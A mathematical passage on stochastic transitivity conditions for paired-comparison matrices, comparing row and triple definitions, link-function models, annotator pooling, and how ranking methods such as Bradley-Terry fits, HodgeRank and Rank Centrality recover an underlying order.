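$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows never cross, so the row form holds with the order 1, 2, 3. The triple form fails, because item 2 beats item 3 with probability only 0.6. Since item 2 beats item 1 with probability 0.5 and item 1 beats item 3 with probability 0.9, the triple form requires that probability to be at least 0.9.

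In the triple form, tied items must have identical rows, because the main step of the proof applies in both directions when $M_{ij} = 1/2$. The row form lets tied items differ in how they do against other items. The two definitions are otherwise equivalent.

Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, state that the two definitions are equivalent and give a proof because they found none in print. Their row form requires win probabilities to be "increasing" in an item's rank, which a footnote defines as non-decreasing. The proof assumes that if an item wins at least half its comparisons with another, it ranks at least as high, which is false for item 2 above. Reading "increasing" strictly would make that step valid, but the triple form would then no longer imply the row form, since the triple form allows two identical items. The mistake doesn't affect their main result on the Bradley-Terry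 model, that it can match or come arbitrarily close to any expected win totals that a random tournament can produce. The proof of that result needs only the direction from triples to rows, which is correct.

Shah and colleagues make a related slip when they say that every SST matrix clearly satisfies the moderate and weak versions of transitivity, which they define by triples. One of their own SST matrices has $M_{12} = M_{23} = 1/2$ and $M_{13} = 1$. Item 3 wins half the time against item 2, which wins half the time against item 1, but item 3 never beats item 1. This violates even their weak version. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* avoids the problem by defining all the versions relative to one fixed order.

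No one could tell from a finite dataset which definition is right, because every matrix that satisfies the row form is arbitrarily close to matrices that satisfy the triple form. For example, mixing the matrix above with 2% of a judge who always follows the order 1, 2, 3 changes the three probabilities to 0.51, 0.902 and 0.608, which satisfy both forms. A smaller percentage would also work.

Ties do matter for ranking methods, though. Shah and colleagues describe three groups of items of equal size. Items in the first two groups beat each other half the time, but the first group always beats the third, while the second beats it only three quarters of the time. One natural method picks the order that contradicts the fewest results. Swapping the first two groups affects only the comparisons between them, so this method puts them in the wrong order about half the time, even though their records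 against the third group show which is stronger.

Ties also affect whether experimental data violate SST. In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo reported an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and each won half the time against the other. A third, slightly larger rectangle won 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape and 67% against the one with a different shape. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) presents these figures as a violation of strong transitivity, and they do violate the triple form. But the row form holds if the rectangle with the different shape ranks second, because it does better than the other small rectangle against the large one (33% against 15%) and the two have equal chances everywhere else. The example is therefore compatible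 with SST as most recent statistical work defines it.

Another experiment that He and Natenzon describe does violate both forms. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer had 21 Caltech students choose between lotteries. For each student, they adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until the two were about equally attractive, then compared both with decoys. Against a decoy that was better than the low-risk lottery in every respect, the low-risk lottery won 5% of the time and the high-risk one 22%. Against a decoy that was worse than the low-risk lottery in every respect, the low-risk lottery won 96% of the time and the high-risk one 67%. Because the low-risk lottery did worse than the high-risk one against the first decoy and better against the second, no order of the lotteries satisfies SST.

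### One score per item

Neither definition mentions quality scores, but SST turns out to be equivalent to a kind of score model. David Krantz had proposed in 1964 that win probabilities might take the form

$$M_{ij} = F(u_i, u_j)$$

where $u_i$ is a single number for item $i$ and $F$ is strictly increasing in the first number and strictly decreasing in the second. This is called simple scalability. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which $F(u_i, u_j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j)$. Tversky and Russo proved that simple scalability is equivalent to a strict version of the triple form, which adds that if $M_{ij}$ and $M_{jk}$ are both above 1/2, then $M_{ik}$ must be strictly greater than both.

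The strict version rules out some reasonable models. Suppose the better of two items always wins with probability 2/3, however large the gap in quality. Then $M_{12} = M_{23} = M_{13} = 2/3$, which satisfies SST in both forms but not the strict version. Ryan worked out which score model corresponds to each condition when the set of items is finite:

| Condition on $M$ | Equivalent condition on $F$ and the scores |
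|---|---|
| Strict triple form | $F$ strictly increasing in $u_i$ and strictly decreasing in $u_j$ |
| Triple form | $F$ never falls in $u_i$ and never rises in $u_j$; $u_i \ge u_j$ exactly when $M_{ij} \ge 1/2$ |
| Row form | $F$ never falls in $u_i$ and never rises in $u_j$ |

To construct scores from a matrix that satisfies the triple form, we sort the items by the majority order, number them from the bottom up, and give tied items the same number. We then define $F(u_i, u_j)$ to be the entry $M_{ij}$. This is well defined because tied items have identical rows, and the row inequalities make $F$ nondecreasing in its first argument and nonincreasing in its second. $F$ is only a lookup table, and the scores contain no information beyond the order, so any increasing transformation of them would work equally well if the table were adjusted to match.

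An SST model can therefore describe each item by one number, as the Bradley-Terry model does, but the win probability can depend on both numbers, not only on the gap between them. For example, the same gap might affect the win probability more among good items than among bad ones.

### Four cars

We can try to remove that dependence by spacing the scores differently, for example by stretching the top of the scale if a gap matters more there. This always works for three items. List them from best to worst, and make the gap with the higher win probability 2 and the other gap 1. The gap between the first and third items is then 3. SST guarantees that the three win probabilities never decrease as the gap grows, so some link function $F$ fits them. ($F$ may need flat stretches, which Shah and colleagues allow.) An experiment on three items can therefore reject every link function only by rejecting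 SST as well. Davidson and Marschak, whose experiment used triples of wagers, recognized that the two hypotheses are nearly equivalent for three items.

With four items, stretching the scale can fail. Shah and colleagues give this matrix for four cars, listed from best to worst:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.75 & 0.875 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.875 & 1 \\ 0.125 & 0.125 & 0.5 & 0.625 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.375 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

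The rows don't cross and there are no ties, so $M$ satisfies both forms of SST. Suppose that a link function and scores $w_1, \dots, w_4$ could produce it. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4 (0.75 against 0.625), so

$$w_1 - w_2 > w_3 - w_4$$

But car 1 beats car 3 less often than car 2 beats car 4 (0.875 against 1), so $w_1 - w_3 < w_2 - w_4$. Adding $w_3 - w_2$ to both sides gives

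$$w_1 - w_2 < w_3 - w_4$$

which contradicts the first inequality. The argument uses nothing about $F$ except that it never decreases. It is a case of what Davidson and Marschak called the quadruple condition, which every strictly increasing link function must satisfy: if $M_{ij} \ge M_{kl}$, then $M_{ik} \ge M_{jl}$.

Buyers could easily produce such a matrix. In an example from Shah and colleagues, four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter and rank in the same order for comfort. The buyer always picks the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometers per liter, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. Fuel economy therefore decides car 1 against car 4 and car 2 against car 4, and comfort decides the other four pairs. Car 2 always beats car 4 because their fuel economy differs by 12, while car 1 sometimes loses to car 3 because theirs differs by only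 8.

Link functions fail because they assume that only differences matter. Shah and colleagues conclude that the problem is reducing each item to a single factor, which isn't quite right. By Ryan's result, one number per car is enough to describe the matrix if $F$ can be any monotone table. Having two factors is one natural way to violate the assumption about differences, because the factor that decides a comparison can change from pair to pair.

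Their Proposition 1 extends the example to any number of items. It states that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $n \ge 4$, some SST matrix $M$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left( M_{ij} - F(w_i - w_j) \right)^2 \ge c$$

for every link function $F$ and all scores $w$. When $n$ is divisible by 4, the construction replaces each car with $n/4$ identical cars. Take one car of each type. By the argument above, a link-function model must either give car 1 against car 2 no higher a probability than car 3 against car 4, or give car 1 against car 3 at least as high a probability as car 2 against car 4. The true probabilities differ by 1/8 in the opposite direction in both cases, so the model must get at least one of them wrong. Since this is true for every such choice of four cars, the errors don't average out as $n$ grows.

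The error is small in this example. The least change needed is to predict 11/16 both for car 1 against car 2 and for car 3 against car 4, and a link function with flat stretches can fit everything else exactly. A quarter of the entries in $M$ are then off by 1/16, and the root mean square error over the whole matrix is 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. The changed model still puts the cars in the right order. The proposition shows that the error of a link-function model need not vanish with more items or more data, but it doesn't show that the error is large.

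The standard logistic and normal link functions have no flat stretches, so they do worse than the best possible link. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the error of a fitted Thurstone model on matrices like this one stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew, while the error of a method that assumes no link function shrank toward zero.

### Moderate and weak transitivity

SST can also be too strict. In a well-known example that Luce and Suppes attributed to the statistician Leonard Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then shown a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and still cannot decide between it and the pony. But between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell. The triple form then requires the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. This example too has an exact tie,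 and the row form still holds if the pony is ranked above the plain bicycle. But if the child leaned even slightly toward the plain bicycle over the pony, the rows would cross.

The difficulty is that similar items are easier to compare. Moderate stochastic transitivity allows for this by replacing the maximum in the triple form with the minimum:

$$\text{if } M_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } M_{jk} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } M_{ik} \ge \min(M_{ij}, M_{jk})$$

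He and Natenzon proved that a slightly stricter version, which differs only in some cases of exact equality, is equivalent to a model of the form

$$M_{ij} = F\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{d_{ij}}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ measures how different the two items are. It must behave like a distance, so that $d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk}$. The bicycles are close together and the pony is far from both, so a small difference in quality is decisive between the bicycles and nearly invisible next to the pony. If $d_{ij}$ is the same for all pairs, the model reduces to an ordinary link function.

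To see why such a model is moderately transitive, suppose $u_i \ge u_j \ge u_k$. Then

$$\frac{u_i - u_k}{d_{ik}} \ge \frac{(u_i - u_j) + (u_j - u_k)}{d_{ij} + d_{jk}} \ge \min\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{d_{ij}}, \frac{u_j - u_k}{d_{jk}}\right)$$

The first inequality is the distance condition. The second holds because a ratio of sums always lies between the two separate ratios.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that $M_{ik} \ge 1/2$ in the same situation, which means the majority order exists. He and Natenzon showed that it corresponds to the same formula without the distance condition, so $d_{ik}$ can be large even if $d_{ij}$ and $d_{jk}$ are small.

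Each class of models in the table contains the classes above it, provided that SST, moderate and weak transitivity all refer to the same order. The matrix in each row belongs to that row's class but not to the class above. For three items, three probabilities specify a matrix.

| Class | Requirement | Matrix that the class above excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry; Thurstone | Logistic link; normal link | – |
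| Any link function | $M_{ij} = F(w_i - w_j)$ | $M_{12} = 0.7$, $M_{23} = 0.6$, $M_{13} = 0.9$ |
| SST | Rows never cross | The four cars |
| Moderate | $M_{ik} \ge \min(M_{ij}, M_{jk})$ | $M_{12} = 0.63$, $M_{23} = 0.84$, $M_{13} = 0.69$ |
| Weak | $M_{ik} \ge 1/2$ | $M_{12} = M_{23} = 0.95$, $M_{13} = 0.51$ |
| No restriction | – | $M_{12} = M_{23} = M_{31} = 2/3$ |

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are on the same line because neither is a special case of the other. The matrix below them comes from the thirty comparisons. If the probabilities for the two adjacent pairs are 0.7 and 0.6, both models require $M_{13} = 0.78$ to two decimals.

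The matrix on the "Moderate" line comes from experiments by Lea and Ryan on female túngara frogs, which choose mates by the males' calls. The frogs preferred male 1 to male 2 in 63% of trials, male 2 to male 3 in 84%, and male 1 to male 3 in 69%. The last figure violates SST, which requires at least 84%, but satisfies moderate transitivity, which requires at least 63%. The matrix on the "Weak" line has a majority order, but its two near-certain wins imply almost nothing about the third comparison. The last matrix is Condorcet's cycle.

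He and Natenzon also measured how much each condition restricts the data. Suppose the majority order of three items is 1, 2, 3 and the win probabilities $M_{12}$, $M_{23}$ and $M_{13}$ are all different. These probabilities can be ordered by size in six ways. Weak transitivity allows all six, moderate transitivity excludes the two in which $M_{13}$ is the smallest, and SST allows only the two in which it is the largest. For five items, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings that weak transitivity allows.

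### Annotators who share an order

Datasets of human preferences usually pool the judgments of many people, few of whom judge the same pair often enough to reveal their own win probabilities. SST suits such data because its inequalities survive averaging. Suppose that annotator $a$ has the matrix $M^{(a)}$ and makes a share $\lambda_a$ of the judgments on every pair. If all annotators satisfy SST with the same order, then whenever $i$ ranks above $j$,

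$$\sum_a \lambda_a M^{(a)}_{ik} \ge \sum_a \lambda_a M^{(a)}_{jk}$$

because the inequality holds for each annotator separately. The pooled matrix therefore satisfies SST with that order. In geometric terms, as Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, observes, the SST matrices for a given order form a convex set. The Bradley-Terry matrices do not, so pooling can break the model even if it is true of every annotator.

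Suppose a careful annotator and a careless one compare three chatbot responses. Both follow the Bradley-Terry model and agree that the responses are equally spaced in quality. The careful annotator prefers each response to the next best at odds of 9:1, and the careless one at odds of 3:2. Each makes half of the judgments on every pair.

| | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
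| Careless annotator | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.692 |
| Pooled | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.840 |

The pooled matrix satisfies SST but does not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the pooled odds of 3:1 for response 1 over response 2 and 3:1 for response 2 over response 3 would multiply to 9:1, giving response 1 a 90% chance against response 3 instead of 84%. The careless annotator's mistakes limit how lopsided the pooled results can be. If that annotator flipped a coin every time, even a perfect response could win at most 75% of the pooled comparisons against a terrible one.

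These two annotators differ only in carefulness, so their pooled matrix still has a link function. If annotator $a$ prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_a(w_i - w_j))$, where $\beta_a$ measures carefulness, the pooled probability depends only on the difference $t = w_i - w_j$:

$$F(t) = \sum_a \lambda_a\, \sigma(\beta_a t)$$

This function is increasing but not logistic. A researcher who knew how careful the annotators were could use it in place of $\sigma$.

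No link function may work if the annotators agree on the order but disagree about the spacing. Suppose that, out of four responses, one annotator prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 at odds of 9:1 but sees no difference between 3 and 4. The other sees no difference among 1, 2 and 3 but prefers each of them to 4 at odds of 4:1. Both follow the Bradley-Terry model, and neither ever favors a response that the other ranks lower. Pooling them equally gives

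$$M_{12} = 0.70, \quad M_{34} = 0.65, \quad M_{13} \approx 0.74, \quad M_{24} = 0.85$$

As with the four cars, response 1 beats 2 more often than 3 beats 4, but 1 beats 3 less often than 2 beats 4. The pooled matrix satisfies SST, but no link function can produce it.

Averaging doesn't preserve moderate transitivity in the same way. Suppose one annotator has $M_{12} = 0.9$, $M_{23} = 0.6$ and $M_{13} = 0.65$, and another has the first two numbers reversed. Both are moderately transitive with the order 1, 2, 3. Their average has $M_{12} = M_{23} = 0.75$ and $M_{13} = 0.65$, so it isn't moderately transitive. The definition only requires $M_{13}$ to be at least the minimum of the other two probabilities, so it can be below one of them. It is below $M_{12}$ for the first annotator and below $M_{23}$ for the second, and in the average it is below both.

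The guarantee for SST requires that the annotators share an order and that the mix of annotators be the same for every pair. Si shows that pooling people with different orders can break SST even if each of them is perfectly consistent. A varying mix can break it even when the annotators agree about the order. If the careful annotator in the first example had judged 1 against 2 and 2 against 3, and the careless one had judged 1 against 3, the win probabilities would be 0.90, 0.90 and 0.69, which violate SST and even moderate transitivity. Assigning comparisons to annotators at random prevents this.

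## Why ranking by scores or wins recovers the underlying order

An item that does at least as well as another against every opponent must also do at least as well on average. This is why counting wins recovers the order that both the Bradley-Terry model and SST assume. The same reasoning applies to more elaborate methods, including a Bradley-Terry fit to data that the model could not have generated. It no longer applies when two rows of $M$ cross, and the methods can then produce orders that differ from the majority order and from each other.

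### From rows to averages

Take the case with quality scores first, so that $M_{ij} = F(w_i - w_j)$ for a strictly increasing link function. The argument has three steps:

1. If $w_i > w_j$, then $w_i - w_k > w_j - w_k$ for every item $k$.
2. Since $F$ is strictly increasing, $M_{ik} > M_{jk}$ for every $k$.
3. Averaging over $k$ gives $\tau_i > \tau_j$.

The result holds for any strictly increasing link $F$, including the logistic link and Thurstone's normal link.

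Shah and Wainwright's approach to ranking drops step 1. SST assumes the conclusion of step 2 directly, except that it allows equality. If $i$ ranks above $j$, then in

$$\tau_i - \tau_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \left(M_{ik} - M_{jk}\right)$$

no term is negative, so $\tau_i \ge \tau_j$. The terms for $k = i$ and $k = j$ are both equal to $M_{ij} - 1/2$, which gives a lower bound on the gap:

$$\tau_i - \tau_j \ge \frac{2M_{ij} - 1}{n}$$

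Whenever one item beats another more than half the time, it has a strictly higher average win rate, though the gap can be tiny. If an item beats its neighbor 60% of the time in a set of 100 items and the two do equally well against every other item, their averages differ by only 0.002. A smaller gap means the ranking needs more data, but it doesn't change which order is correct.

In a balanced design, where every pair is compared $N$ times, item $i$'s expected number of wins is $N(n\tau_i - 1/2)$. Subtracting $1/2$ removes the item's hypothetical comparison with itself. Expected wins therefore rank the items in the same order as $\tau$.

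### When averages tie

With a strictly increasing link function, two items have the same average only if they have the same score. SST allows equal win probabilities, so items at different ranks can also have the same average. If $i$ ranks above $j$ and $\tau_i = \tau_j$, the differences between row $i$ and row $j$ are nonnegative and sum to zero, so the rows are identical. We then cannot distinguish the items by any comparison, so either may come first. If $\tau_i > \tau_j$, then $j$ cannot rank above $i$, because that would require $\tau_j \ge \tau_i$. Sorting the items by $\tau$ and breaking ties arbitrarily therefore always gives an order that satisfies the row form of SST.

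The averages can also separate items that tie head to head. In the earlier matrix with $M_{12} = 0.5$, $M_{13} = 0.9$ and $M_{23} = 0.6$, the averages are $\tau_1 \approx 0.63$ and $\tau_2 \approx 0.53$. Item 1 ranks first, as the row form requires, because it is more likely than item 2 to beat item 3.

Counting majorities would miss this difference. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) defines both kinds of count. An item's Borda score is the sum of its win probabilities, and its Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats more than half the time. Items 1 and 2 both have a Copeland score of one, since each beats only item 3. The names can be confusing because Shah and Wainwright attribute to Copeland the method of counting every comparison won, which estimates the Borda score.

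### A Bradley-Terry fit ranks by wins

With balanced data, Bradley-Terry scores fitted by maximum likelihood always rank the items by their number of wins, whatever process produced the results. The fit can therefore get the order right even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. The model requires the log-odds around every triangle of items to cancel, and SST does not.

The proof applies the three steps above to the fitted model instead of the true one. Let $\hat w_i$ be the fitted scores and $\hat M_{ij} = \sigma(\hat w_i - \hat w_j)$ the fitted win probabilities. The likelihood equations make each item's actual wins equal to its expected wins, so if every pair meets $N$ times,

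$$W_i = N\sum_{j \ne i} \hat M_{ij}$$

Dividing by $N$ and adding $\hat M_{ii} = 1/2$ to both sides gives

$$\frac{W_i}{N} + \frac{1}{2} = \sum_{j} \hat M_{ij} = n\hat\tau_i$$

where $\hat\tau_i$ is item $i$'s average win probability under the fitted model. The number of wins $W_i$ therefore has the same order as $\hat\tau_i$. But $\hat M$ is a Bradley-Terry matrix, so $\hat\tau_i$ has the same order as $\hat w_i$. Hence $\hat w_i > \hat w_j$ exactly when $W_i > W_j$.

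This part of the argument holds for any $M$. We need SST only to conclude that, given enough data, the order by wins is the underlying order. If $M$ were a Condorcet cycle, the fit would still rank by wins, but there would be no underlying order to recover.

The proof requires finite fitted scores, which do not exist if an item wins every comparison. Newman's prior, which adds an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against an average opponent to every item's record, solves this without disturbing the order. The equation becomes

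$$W_i + 1 = N\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(\hat w_i - \hat w_j) + 2\sigma(\hat w_i)$$

If we add $N/2$ to both sides, the right side is again an increasing function of $\hat w_i$, the same one for every item.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the model's agreement with the won-lost order on a balanced schedule as a "familiar result". It also proposes reporting each team's "round-robin winning percentage", which is the team's expected share of wins under the fitted model if it played every other team equally often. This is $\hat\tau_i$ without the comparison of an item with itself. On a balanced schedule, it equals the team's actual winning percentage.

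Tang and colleagues prove the large-sample version of the theorem. Their proof also covers unequal schedules in which the chance that two players meet is the product of one number for each player. They conclude that Elo with suitably shrinking steps also recovers an SST order if players meet uniformly at random, because its updates approach the maximum likelihood solution.

The result extends to people picking one item from a menu of several, where Luce's axiom generalizes the Bradley-Terry model. In *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, Nguyen (2022) proved that if all menus of a given size are equally likely to appear, fitting this model and counting how often people chose each item give the same top $K$ items with enough data. This holds even if the choices follow a different model. In experiments with rankings of sushi, election candidates and racing drivers, the two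 methods were about equally accurate on large samples, and counting was several orders of magnitude faster.

When the data are balanced, fitting the Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking as counting wins, including any mistakes in that ranking. Someone who wants only an order therefore gains nothing by fitting the model.

Thurstone's model does not have quite the same property, because its likelihood equations don't match win totals. When rows cross, its fitted scores need not follow the order by wins. Under SST they still follow the underlying order, at least once there are enough balanced data for the observed fractions to match $M$. To see this, let $a(t) = \Phi'(t)/\Phi(t)$, which is positive and decreasing. If we hold the other fitted scores fixed and give item $i$ the score $x$, the slope of the log-likelihood is proportional to

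$$G_i(x) = \sum_{j}\left[M_{ij}\,a(x - \hat w_j) - (1 - M_{ij})\,a(\hat w_j - x)\right]$$

The sum can include $j = i$, since that term is zero at the fitted score. $G_i(x)$ falls as $x$ rises and reaches zero at the fitted score $\hat w_i$. Raising any entry in item $i$'s row raises $G_i(x)$ at every $x$, so an item with higher entries in its row has a higher fitted score.

### The right order with the wrong probabilities

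An example with three items shows how far the Bradley-Terry probabilities can be off. Let $M_{12} = M_{23} = 0.6$ and $M_{13} = 0.95$. The rows don't cross, so the matrix satisfies SST, and the row averages are about 0.68, 0.50 and 0.32. But the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold. Under it, the odds of item 1 beating item 3 would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25:1, while the actual odds are 19:1.

The matrix looks the same if we reverse the order and swap wins with losses, so the fitted scores must have the form $a$, 0 and $-a$. Matching item 1's wins requires

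$$\sigma(a) + \sigma(2a) = 0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55$$

which gives $a \approx 0.86$. The fitted probabilities are therefore $\hat M_{12} = \hat M_{23} \approx 0.70$ and $\hat M_{13} \approx 0.85$. The order is right, but every fitted probability is off by about 10 percentage points, and more data will not help. A bookmaker who used the model to price a bet on item 3 against item 1 would put its chance at 15%, three times the true figure.

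We could try to correct the probabilities by also estimating the link function from the data. In this example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 fit exactly if $F(1) = 0.6$ and $F(2) = 0.95$. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, estimates the scores and the link function by alternating between two updates. The first adjusts the scores to reduce the error while the link function stays fixed. The second keeps the scores fixed, sorts the pairs by score difference and finds the nondecreasing function that best fits their win rates. For example, if pairs with differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have win rates of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70, the first two rates are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.575. No update increases the error on the training data, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

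The averaging creates flat stretches in the link function, so two items with different scores can have $F(w_i - w_j) = 1/2$ and identical predictions against everyone else. Sorting by score would then put one above the other even though the fitted model predicts no difference between them. Yamasaki therefore ranks by the sum of each item's fitted win probabilities, which is $n\hat\tau_i$. The two rankings are the same when the link function is strictly increasing, by the three steps above, but when it has a flat stretch, only the ranking by $\hat\tau$ shows the tie. Yamasaki regards such ties as an advantage when there are too few data to settle the order.

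### Log-odds and random walks

Other ranking methods give orderings consistent with an SST order for the same reason that counting wins does. With balanced data, each method gives an item a score that increases as the entries in its row increase.

HodgeRank, the method of *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), looks for scores whose differences are as close as possible to some measure of how strongly each pair favors one item. If the measure is the log-odds $L_{ij}$ and all pairs count equally, HodgeRank minimizes

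$$\sum_{i<j}\left(L_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives $\sum_j (L_{ij} - s_i + s_j) = 0$. If the scores sum to zero, this reduces to

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L_{ij}$$

An item's score is its average log-odds of winning. Log-odds increase with win probability, so an item whose row of $M$ has higher entries gets a higher score. If we replace the log-odds with the difference $M_{ij} - M_{ji}$, the same calculation gives $s_i = 2\tau_i - 1$, and HodgeRank becomes the Borda count.

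*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* checks the ranking using the part of the data that the scores fail to explain. In the three-item example, the log-odds around the triangle sum to about −2.1 instead of zero. This is evidence against any set of scores on the log-odds scale, but not against the order, which SST guarantees here. The method is also much easier to compute than a Kemeny ranking (the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons), which is computationally intractable in general.

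Log-odds are infinite when an item wins every comparison with an opponent. The version of HodgeRank in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* omits such pairs, which is a poor solution for ranking because an item that beat all its opponents 10–0 would have no pairs left to determine its score. Adding an imaginary win and loss to each pair keeps the log-odds finite.

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) ranks items by the same kind of random walk as the winner-stays-on pool table, with the observed win fractions in place of $M$. An item's score $\pi_i$ is the long-run share of time the walk spends at that item. On simulated Bradley-Terry data, the method was about as accurate as maximum likelihood.

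To show that it respects an SST order, we can use the fact that in the long run the walk must leave each item as often as it arrives. With balanced data and win fractions equal to $M$, this means

$$\pi_i \sum_j M_{ji} = \sum_j \pi_j M_{ij}$$

The sums can include $j = i$, which adds $\pi_i/2$ to each side. Since $\sum_j M_{ji} = n(1 - \tau_i)$,

$$\pi_i = \frac{\sum_j \pi_j M_{ij}}{n(1 - \tau_i)}$$

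If item $i$'s row is at least as high as item $k$'s, its numerator is at least as large and its denominator is no larger, so $\pi_i \ge \pi_k$. The method differs from counting wins because beating an item adds more to the numerator if the walk spends a lot of time at that item.

Here are the win probabilities that each method's scores imply for the three-item example, if we treat them as Bradley-Terry scores:

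| | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Average log-odds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

All three give the order 1, 2, 3, but their probabilities differ, and none are correct. Rank Centrality gives different probabilities for the first two pairs, although the true ones are equal. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, all three would match $M$.

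### When the rows cross

If item 1 does better than item 2 head to head but worse against some third item, the terms in $\tau_1 - \tau_2$ have different signs and the sum can go either way. Take $M_{12} = M_{13} = 0.51$ and $M_{23} = 1$. This matrix is moderately transitive, since $M_{13}$ is as large as the smaller of the other two, and its majority order is 1, 2, 3. But the averages are

$$\tau_1 = \frac{0.5 + 0.51 + 0.51}{3} \approx 0.51, \qquad \tau_2 = \frac{0.49 + 0.5 + 1}{3} \approx 0.66$$

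Item 2 comes first because it always beats item 3. A Bradley-Terry fit to balanced data also puts item 2 first, but it estimates a 67% chance that item 2 beats item 1, and the true probability is 49%. Rank Centrality also gives the order 2, 1, 3. Crossing rows can cause the same error in all of these methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that their shared order is the majority order.

Copeland's count would recover the majority order here, as it does whenever that order exists and no pairs tie. But it depends entirely on distinguishing 51% from 49%. Even with a thousand comparisons per pair, there is about a one in four chance that item 1 would lose most of its comparisons with item 2.

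Unequal noise produces this pattern naturally. In Thurstone's account, suppose the momentary reactions to three items are normal with means 1, 0.5 and 0, but the first has a standard deviation of 5 and the other two have 0.1. The win probabilities are

$$M_{12} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{5^2 + 0.1^2}}\right) \approx 0.54, \quad M_{13} \approx 0.58, \quad M_{23} \approx 0.9998$$

The first item is the best on average and beats each of the other two more than half the time, but its average win probability is 0.54, while the second item's is 0.65. This could happen to a cook whose dishes are sometimes superb and sometimes inedible, when compared with two reliable but less gifted colleagues.

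With independent normal noise, $M_{ij}$ depends on the difference in means divided by $\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation for item $i$. This divisor satisfies the distance condition in He and Natenzon's model, so unequal normal noise can violate SST but never moderate transitivity. Nguyen points out that other kinds of independent noise can violate even weak transitivity when each item has a different distribution. For example, suppose the reaction to A is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the reaction to B is 1, 6 or 8, and the reaction to C is 3, 5 or 7. All three have a mean of 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

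### The low-noise condition

SST is sufficient for the averages to follow the majority order, but it isn't necessary. The female frogs' choices among three males violate SST, yet the males' average win probabilities are 0.61, 0.57 and 0.32, in the majority order. Splitting the difference between two averages shows why:

$$n(\tau_i - \tau_j) = (2M_{ij} - 1) + \sum_{k \ne i,j}\left(M_{ik} - M_{jk}\right)$$

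The first term is the head-to-head advantage, and the rest compare the two items against other opponents. Male 1 did worse than male 2 against male 3 by 0.15, but its head-to-head advantage was 0.26. In the 0.51 matrix, the head-to-head advantage is 0.02 and the deficit against other opponents is 0.49. The first term cannot exceed 1, while the sum of the other terms can grow with the number of items, so in a large set the head-to-head result may have almost no influence on the ranking.

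In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal take the agreement itself as a condition on $M$, which they call "low-noise":

$$\text{if } M_{ij} > \tfrac12, \text{ then } \tau_i > \tau_j$$

The condition's name is a little misleading, because a matrix in which the better item wins each comparison with probability 0.51 satisfies it despite being almost all noise. Every SST matrix also satisfies it, by the lower bound on $\tau_i - \tau_j$.

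Shah and colleagues incorrectly describe this condition as identical to weak stochastic transitivity. The 0.51 matrix satisfies weak transitivity but not the low-noise condition, since $M_{12} > 1/2$ and $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. If no pairs tie, the low-noise condition implies weak transitivity, because it rules out majority cycles. The averages would have to fall at every step around such a cycle, which is impossible. Moderate transitivity neither implies the low-noise condition nor follows from it. The 0.51 matrix is moderately transitive but not low-noise, and a matrix with $M_{12} = M_{23} = 0.95$ and $M_{13} = 0.51$ is low-noise but not moderately transitive.

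Rajkumar and Agarwal asked which methods return a correct ranking as the data grow, meaning one that contradicts $M$ on as few pairs as possible. The middle column gives the condition under which they proved each method converges. The right column assumes balanced data and an SST matrix without ties, and follows from the arguments about rows.

| Method | Condition for convergence | Also correct under SST? |
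|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | Bradley-Terry | Yes |
| HodgeRank with log-odds | Bradley-Terry | Yes |
| Borda count | Low-noise | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood | Low-noise | Yes |
| Ranking by a support vector machine | Generalized low-noise | Yes |

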